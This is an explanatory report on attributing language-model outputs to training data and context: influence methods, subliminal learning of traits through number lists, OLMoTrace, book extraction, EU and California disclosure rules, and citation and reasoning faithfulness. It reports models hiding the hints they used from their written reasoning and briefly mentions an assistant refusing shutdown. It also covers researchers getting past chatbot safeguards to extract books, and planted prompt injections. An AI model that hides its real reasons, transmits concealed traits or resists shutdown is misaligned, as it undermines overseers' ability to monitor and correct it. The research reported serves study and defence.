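An ordinary influence function starts from an answer and may pick up incidental details. For example, one misaligned answer recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy, and the influence function linked it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence instead starts from a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil". It replaces the gradient of the loss on the answer with the gradient of the trait's strength. This method linked the same answer to examples about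 oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. They removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the rest, and had another model score how evil the resulting models were. This lowered the score on every dataset, and ranking by Concept Influence worked best on all four. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples sometimes produced a more malicious model than training on the full dataset.

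The researchers also tried the Vector Filter, a much simpler method that needs no gradients. It runs the model on each training example z and calculates v · a(z), which measures how far the model's activity, a(z), points in the direction of the trait, v.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

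The Vector Filter was 20.4 times as fast as an influence function, whereas Concept Influence was no faster. The times for the two slower methods exclude calculating the inverse Hessian, so the comparison understates the Vector Filter's advantage. But the Vector Filter selects examples that resemble the trait, rather than examples whose removal would reduce it. It sometimes failed completely on a dataset of wrong answers to mathematics problems, perhaps because those answers don't resemble evil behaviour.

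The Vector Filter did better on OASST1, a collection of real conversations with a small share of toxic ones. Training Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same score for following instructions and an evil score of 0.8. The result is useful, although the evil score was low to begin with.

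The format of training data may also cause unwanted behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied models that reject true facts when a question takes a particular form. Their tool, TURF, traces such failures to specific data used after pretraining. Developers often assemble this data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model can learn accidental links between a set's format and its content. Someone who searched the data for false statements could easily miss such a link.

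### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can acquire a trait from training data that contains no mention of it. A team led by Alex Cloud reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe reproduced it with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

Researchers started with two copies of the same model. They gave one copy, the teacher, an instruction saying that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only replies containing nothing but whole numbers below 1,000. For example, one teacher told that it loved owls added 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857 to a list. They then fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on 30,000 such replies without showing it the instruction. Afterwards the student was more likely to name the teacher's animal as its favourite,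 and with Llama it did so almost every time.

The instruction must have slightly changed which numbers the teacher chose. Those changes might have a meaning that people could look for. For example, a teacher that loves cats might choose more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the parameters that the teacher and student shared. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but it made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They concluded that the trait is passed on largely through accidental connections in the parameters, though they tried only one version of the noise test.

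Meaning may still have some influence on what a student model learns from its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often picked up a colour related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own favourite. We would have no reason to expect this if the connections were purely accidental.

A search by content can't reliably find such data, because the lists don't contain the word "owl" and their meaning is unrelated to owls. Cloud's team asked other language models to inspect the data and placed large numbers of examples in a model's context, but neither approach revealed the trait. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in the original model's activity as it processed the lists, so the Vector Filter would presumably fail too.

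Gradients did slightly better. When Hadley and Gultepe gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector instead of an instruction, the gradients in Gemma pointed partly along that vector. The signal was weaker in Llama, and they found none in either model when they used an instruction. They could recognise even the clearest signal only because they already had directions for the animals they were looking for.

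An accurate influence estimate would rank the number lists highly, because they caused the student's preference. But a person reading the results would see only numbers and might dismiss them as noise. Other text that ranks highly but looks irrelevant may also have had an influence. The comics podcast that ranked first for Cadillac is probably noise, but its content alone can't prove that.

Subliminal learning works most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that a trait can pass between different models if the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Hadley and Gultepe used. If that is correct, other kinds of training may be less vulnerable. But Cloud's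 team also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

A hidden trait may be easier to find in the student model than in its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's parameters, without using the training data. This can reveal which traits the student learned, but not which documents they came from.

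### Which source did this come from?

Someone who asks which sources shaped a chatbot's answer usually expects the name of a page. For a famous quotation, a developer could name the work, but probably not the copy that mattered most. For a fact, the developer might have two lists, one of pages that state the fact and one of pages that made the answer more likely, and would have to say which it was giving. For a calculation, the most accurate reply might be a kind of document, such as pages that explain slopes.

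Berdoz and colleagues still call finding the most influential training data a fundamental open problem. The influence of a whole dataset is easier to determine, at least for fine-tuning, because a developer can leave the dataset out, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This test would identify the number lists as the cause of the owl preference even though nobody can see any reference to owls in them. The developer needs good records of what went into each stage of training, including which model wrote any generated text.

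## What developers know about the contents of their training data

A company can hold every file in a training set without knowing what the files contain, which makes good records hard to keep. In a copyright case in California, Meta named only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If there were more, Meta may have withheld them or failed to find them.

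Having the training data is different from knowing what is in it, which means being able to check whether it includes a particular novel or say how much of it is fiction. Knowing which texts changed the model's answers is a separate problem, called contributive attribution. Developers can check for a novel much better than they can measure its effect, though outsiders see little of either.

### How developers assemble a training set

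The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so anyone can trace how it was selected. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that guess whether a model was trained on a given text, describes the process. The web pages came from a large raw pool called DCLM-Pool. Its creators removed unsuitable pages using rules of thumb, deleted duplicates, scored the remaining pages for quality with a classifier, and kept the top 10%.

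The institute mixed these pages with six other kinds of text: academic papers, scientific preprints, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and software from GitHub. The smaller models trained on 4 trillion tokens, which is one pass through the mix. The largest trained on 6 trillion, going through roughly half of the text twice.

More and more training text is machine-generated. Ettinger and colleagues list five sources of synthetic mathematics that together made up about 19% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage. They also searched that stage's data for material from their planned tests, since a model that had trained on the answers would get misleadingly high scores.

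Each step can leave a record, but some information disappears unless the developer decides to save it.

| Step | Record a developer can keep | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Each page's web address and the date of collection | Who wrote the text and where it first appeared |
| Filtering | The rules, the classifier and each page's score | What was distinctive about the pages that passed |
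| Deduplication | The addresses of the deleted copies | Which copy was the original |
| Mixing | Each source's share and the number of passes | Which documents affected the model |
| Generating text | The model and the prompt that produced it | Which texts that model had learned from |

Suppose the same short story appears on 40 websites, including its author's, and deduplication keeps only the copy on a fan's blog. If the developer didn't save the other 39 addresses, a search for the author's website will find nothing, even though the story is in the data.

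### Searching trillions of tokens

Developers can find a text in their training data by searching for its wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo answer that appear word for word in the training data. For the largest OLMo 2 chatbot, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data used after pretraining.

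Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long. The tool instead uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. If the whole training set were "keep calm and carry on and keep going", the index would look like this:

| Text from this position onwards | Position |
|---|---|
| and carry on and keep going | 3 |
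| and keep going | 6 |
| calm and carry on and keep going | 2 |
| carry on and keep going | 4 |
| going | 8 |
| keep calm and carry on and keep going | 1 |
| keep going | 7 |
| on and keep going | 5 |

Suppose a model writes "and carry a torch". In the sorted list, this phrase would go just above the first row, which also begins with "and carry". No other row can match more of the phrase, because rows that begin alike are next to each other. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match that starts at "and". The tool repeats this lookup for every other starting point in the answer.

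A lookup is fast because each comparison rules out half of the remaining list. The real index, which Liu and colleagues split into 12 parts, needs only about 40 comparisons. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

Most matches are uninteresting, since ordinary phrases appear in many documents. The tool first discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then estimates how unusual each remaining phrase is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. For example, a phrase of five tokens that each make up 2% of the data scores 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. A phrase of three tokens that each make up 0.01% scores 0.0001³, or 1 in a trillion, so it counts as more unusual despite being shorter. The tool keeps the most unusual phrases, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so it keeps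 at most 23 phrases for an answer of 458 tokens.

For each phrase, the tool fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the whole answer, using BM25, the keyword measure that Chang and colleagues also used.

This ranking measures relevance rather than influence, and not very precisely. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the results, and it judged 63% of the top-ranked documents to be on the right topic. A page about heart attack symptoms would not have counted as on topic for a question about breast cancer symptoms.

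Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share. OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, when given 7 tokens of code, but scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower when given more than 15. The score is 100% if the true source always ranks first and 50% if it always ranks second.

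### A match that was not the cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating documents that share wording with an answer as causes of it or as citations that support it. They assume that such documents are likely to have been influential, but call this a heuristic. It often fails. For example, when one assistant refused to be shut down, the passages that influenced its answer had few words in common with it.

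One of the OLMoTrace developers' examples shows how a match could mislead. OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. It wrote out the formula and the result, 210, and OLMoTrace found the same line in data used after pretraining. OLMo might have memorised the line, or it might have learned the method elsewhere and calculated the result.

Liu and colleagues did not retrain the model to test whether the matching document caused the answer, but suppose a developer did. With the document in the training data, the model gives "210" a probability of 0.96. The developer removes the document and retrains the model, and the probability is still 0.96. The retrained model also correctly gives 330 as the number of ways to choose 4 things from 11, a calculation that appears nowhere in the data. In this hypothetical case, the document did not cause the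 answer even though it matched.

Documents from the later stages of training are easier to check. If a copy of the model saved before those stages already writes the line, it must have learned to write it from something else. The Allen Institute publishes such copies.

A single match means even less when the phrase is common. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Many other pages probably contain the same words, so removing the fan fiction from the training data would probably not change the story.

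### Books that deployed models could reproduce

There is much stronger evidence that a book was in the training data when a model reproduces whole pages of it. The open-weight tests on Llama 3.1 70B had found this for several books, but commercial chatbots have safeguards against it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They measured how much of each book appeared in the output, counting only long passages that were nearly word for word. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from one run per model.

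| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to get past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

This book was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried 11 books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. But Claude reproduced almost all of four books, two of them still in copyright. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't show which model had memorised the most. A low figure may only mean that a model's safeguards worked. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue after the first chapter.

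All four models are now old, and the results don't show how much a current chatbot would reproduce. Still, the claim that models keep no copies of their training data was too strong, and the results show this for commercial models as well as open ones.

Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court hearing a case against OpenAI ruled that text memorised inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Judges in two American cases found that training can be fair use, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

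### Why a long exact copy identifies its source

A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage of a novel by chance. Even if it could predict each token correctly half the time from grammar and context, the chance of getting 50 in a row would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. So if a model reproduces a passage that isn't in its context, it was almost certainly trained on that passage. This argument doesn't work for text that follows a rule, such as a list of numbers, because a model can generate that without having seen it.

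Developers can rarely be as confident about the source of a factual answer or a calculation as they can about the source of a long copied passage. The possible sources of a copied passage are copies of the same work, which developers can find in their data by searching for the text.

As with a famous quotation, the developer may still not know which copy the model learned from. A misprint found in only one copy might help identify it, but otherwise the developer depends on its records. The passage also does not show whether the book affected the model's other answers.

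### What a developer could check and what outsiders can see

OLMoTrace works for any model if the operator has the full training data. Liu and colleagues kept their index on 40 terabytes of disks, which is a small expense for a large AI company. A developer could therefore tell a novelist within seconds whether a passage from her book is in its data, and a developer that doesn't know whether a particular text is there has probably chosen not to look. Listing every novel or every magazine is harder because the text isn't labeled by type, so finding them would require building a classifier.

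Outsiders cannot run this search on most commercial models and must rely on what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 for their openness about how they build, test and release models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This doesn't prove that each company became more secretive, because an average can also fall when an index adds new companies or harder questions. Companies usually published their tests of capabilities and risks, but said little about how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

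### The European Union's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers have to name the main public datasets they used and the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by amount of content. They don't have to list individual works or give the proportions in which they mixed their data. The required sections also exclude text that a chatbot retrieves while answering, although the Commission accepts that this text may significantly influence the output.

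In the EU AI Act's training-data summaries, developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* notes that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top range as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and that nobody audits the answers.

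The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, found only five documents to assess in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks after gaining this power.

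Many more summaries have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack a required one. It grades each summary on how clear and complete it is and how useful it would be to someone trying to exercise their rights.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
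| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

These grades don't measure whether the documents are true. A company can also get a high grade because it has less to disclose. For example, Blankvoort and colleagues gave high marks to the image company Bria AI. Its summary describes only licensed data, and the template requires few details about such data.

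The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template for the summaries requires this. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. Common Crawl publishes new versions periodically, so an author who doesn't know which one a developer used can't check whether it included her page.

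The European Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. The AI Office will not check whether developers trained a model on a particular work.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Like the EU's rule, the law doesn't require a list of works.

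The first disclosures were broad. OpenAI's, for example, groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator could not tell from this whether OpenAI used her drawings.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's AI training-transparency law, arguing that it compels speech and would expose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the court found that xAI relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force.

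According to Popular AI, xAI said in its appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Such an account could inform rivals only if xAI knows a good deal about where its data came from, though xAI wouldn't need to know how any of the documents affected the model.

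## Whether a model's citations and explanations reveal its sources

An author who can't search a company's training data can still ask the company's chatbot where it got a piece of information. The chatbot will usually answer, but the answer can look the same whether the information came from a web page, from training or from a passage that the model was given and may have ignored.

### Where a chatbot's references come from

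Suppose a chatbot with live search says that the public library opens at 10 on Sundays, and adds a reference. The reference may be a link to a page that the search tool fetched, in which case it is good evidence that the page was in the model's context. It doesn't show that the page affected the answer, because the model might have answered "10" without it.

A model without a search tool writes a reference token by token, like any other text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that such models, especially early versions of ChatGPT, commonly made up titles, authors and links. An invented reference is fairly easy to catch because nobody can find the work. But a real reference doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that work. A model can learn a book's title from other people's footnotes without having trained on the book,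 and even if it did train on the book, it may have learned the fact elsewhere.

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software fetches a few passages from the web or a company's files, numbers them, and adds them to the context. The model then puts those numbers after its sentences as citations. Researchers can test these citations by removing a passage from the context and running the model again.

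### Measuring how much an answer relies on a passage

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this kind of removal into a general method. ContextCite keeps the original answer fixed, removes random parts of the context many times, and records the probability that the model gives to that answer each time. It then fits a simple model to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

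Here p is the probability of the original answer, vᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the score of passage i, and b is a constant. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose the context for the library question contains the library's page of opening hours, a local blog that also gives the Sunday hours, and a history of the building. Suppose also that removing the history never makes a difference, so each row of the table holds with or without it.

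| Passages present | Probability of the original answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Library page and blog | 0.98 | 4 |
| Library page only | 0.95 | 3 |
| Blog only | 0.88 | 2 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −3 |

Removing either page alone has little effect, so someone who tested one page at a time might conclude that neither mattered. Removing both makes the answer very unlikely. With one run of every combination, the best-fitting score for the library page is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it, which is 3.5 − (−0.5) = 4. The blog scores 3 and the history scores 0. The fit predicts log-odds of 5 when both pages are present, but the true value is 4, because the second page adds less once the model has the first.

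A long context has too many combinations of sentences to try them all. ContextCite therefore adds a penalty that pushes most scores to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter to any one statement. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. When they tested contexts in which an attacker had planted instructions to change the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

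ContextCite's scores are contributive, so a sentence that the model misread should get a high score even though it doesn't support the answer.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Thirty-two extra runs for every answer would take a lot of computing for a busy chatbot. Attention weights are a quicker alternative because the model has already computed them. Averaged over all heads, they did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. This difference fits the mixed record of attention weights as explanations.

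Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used removal experiments to learn how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, gives a passage the score

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + …

where a₁ is the attention that the first head pays to the passage while the model writes the answer, and θ₁ is that head's learned coefficient. In one example, a model listed the distances of a kicker's three field goals in an American football game. One head attended to those three numbers in the match report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. AT2 should give the first head a larger coefficient.

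To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and removed random parts of the context 32 times for each, or 64,000 runs in all. AT2 can then score a new answer in less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 answers, its total computation, including training, falls below that of a method that needs 32 runs per answer. AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every answer, even for a Phi model on which average attention predicted them poorly. Attention weights therefore carry information about what a model uses, but the researchers needed experiments to find out which heads carry it.

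Sources are also harder to trace in long conversations. According to *Tokengeist* (2026), newer methods such as TracLLM and AttnTrace search long contexts for the passages responsible for an output, but treat the context as one flat text. If a chatbot summarised a document ten messages ago and now relies on its own summary, such a method may find the summary and miss the document.

### When the model already knows the answer

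A passage can also get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether a command works in an older version of pandas, a data-analysis library. A passage in the context correctly says that it does, but the model may have already learned this in training. In that case, removing the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage scores about as low as an irrelevant one.

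Trinh and colleagues compared how four methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, ranked passages for a model before and after fine-tuning taught it some of the same material. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement for Llama 3 8B was only 0.36 to 0.43. They also adapted the methods to detect whether a passage's information was already in the model's parameters, and concluded that the adapted methods couldn't.

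The researchers call these low scores unfaithful. That seems a little harsh, because the passage did make little difference to the answer. But a system that discarded low-scoring passages might lose the evidence a reader needs to check the claim.

As with the shop's returns policy, changing a passage can be more informative than removing it. If someone changes the number on the library's page to 11 and the chatbot then answers "11", the model follows the page when it conflicts with training. But this doesn't show whether the original "10" came from the page or from training.

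### Citations attached after the answer

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause it. If a model answers from memory that the capital of Germany is Berlin and then finds a supporting page to cite, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization. Some systems do it by design, writing the answer first and searching for supporting pages afterwards.

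The researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so a citation to the altered document suggests that the model was matching words. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it before for something else.

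In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B and added a control without the pasted words. The control changed the results most for documents that the model had already cited. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited 79 to 90% of these documents with the pasted words and 100% without them, because the researchers had chosen documents it was already citing. When they counted only citations for the statement that the words came from, the pasted words accounted for 11 to 20%.

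Their main test used passages that the search had returned but the model had not cited. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still available.

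They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning from the same Qwen model. The table shows how often the pasted words moved a citation. The first three sets of questions use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
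| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training the agents to find correct answers did not make their citations detectably more faithful, which is unsurprising because the training never rewarded them for citing the passage they had used. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The study could easily have missed differences smaller than about 7 percentage points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

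Khan and Bhuyan interpret the 14% as the share of citations that are unfaithful, but the test doesn't quite measure that. The model may have used the Ledger article both times and labelled it wrongly only after the change. The altered passage also contains the words, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. The figures are better evidence of how easily a few words can change which passage a model cites. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower than 14%.

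van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism by using activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one, and measured whether it preferred to follow the answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. The decision depended heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's activity at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors.

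Van Dort and Heuss suggest that one process in the model determines whether it cites a source, while another runs alongside it and produces the answer. Consistent with this, strengthening the components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the accuracy of the answers. The result also suggests that a developer could make a chatbot cite more often without making it rely more on its documents. But they studied one small model and did not trace how it produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than they suggest.

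### Explanations that leave out a cause

A user can also ask the model to explain its answer, or can read the reasoning it writes before answering. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper led by Miles Turpin, found that such explanations can misrepresent the reason for an answer. For example, when the researchers put the correct option first in every example question in the prompt, models became more likely to choose the first option for a new question, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

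Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers added hints to test questions and made some of the hints deliberately wrong. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, it has probably used the hint, and an honest account of its reasoning should include that. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

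According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, further training with reinforcement learning at first made the reasoning more open, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objected that using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing it down. On a hard problem, the model might have to write out the steps that matter. Anthropic's researchers accept that their result applies to tasks that don't require written reasoning. The objection is a good reason to trust written reasoning when monitoring difficult work, but it gives less reason to trust what a model writes about its sources, because copying a date from a passage takes no more reasoning than following a hint.

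Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that models' reasoning is becoming less visible. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only manage problems that take six minutes.

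### Whether models can report on their own activity

Asking a model about its thoughts can't show whether it has access to them, because an invented account may sound just like a true one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by using a steering vector to add a known concept to a model's activity. Lindsey then asked whether the model noticed anything and could compare its answer with the added concept.

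According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the added concept in about 20% of trials, and less capable models did much worse. Even 20% is surprising, because nobody had trained the models to do this. Large open models can sometimes detect that something is unusual but not identify it, and they then guess common words such as "apple".

A 20% success rate is too low for anyone to rely on a model's account of what it used. Better introspection might let a model report which passage in the context affected an answer, but it probably wouldn't let the model identify the training documents, because the parameters keep no record of them. If a chatbot says it learned a fact from a particular encyclopedia, it is most likely naming a plausible place to find that fact.

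### Source questions that an outsider can answer

Someone with only the chat window can't run ContextCite on most commercial chatbots, because the method needs the probability of a fixed answer. They can run a simpler version by pasting a document into a new conversation with search and memory turned off, asking the question ten times, then removing or editing the document and asking ten more times. If the chatbot answers "10" nine times with the library's page and once without it, the page clearly affects the answer. A single run of each might mislead, because answers vary.

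| Question | Test from outside | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | Open the link or search a catalogue | Whether the model invented the reference |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the relevant passage | Whether the citation is correct |
| Does a supplied document affect the answer? | Remove or edit it and ask repeatedly | Whether the answer depends on it |
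| Is the model's stated reason real? | Change only that part of the prompt | Whether that part matters, but not whether the model left out another cause |
| Did the model train on a particular text? | Ask it to continue a long, distinctive passage | An exact continuation is strong evidence that it did, while a failure shows little |
| Which training documents taught it a fact? | None | Nothing reliable |

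To answer the last question, an outsider would need a model whose parameters and training data are both public, and even then could usually only estimate it.
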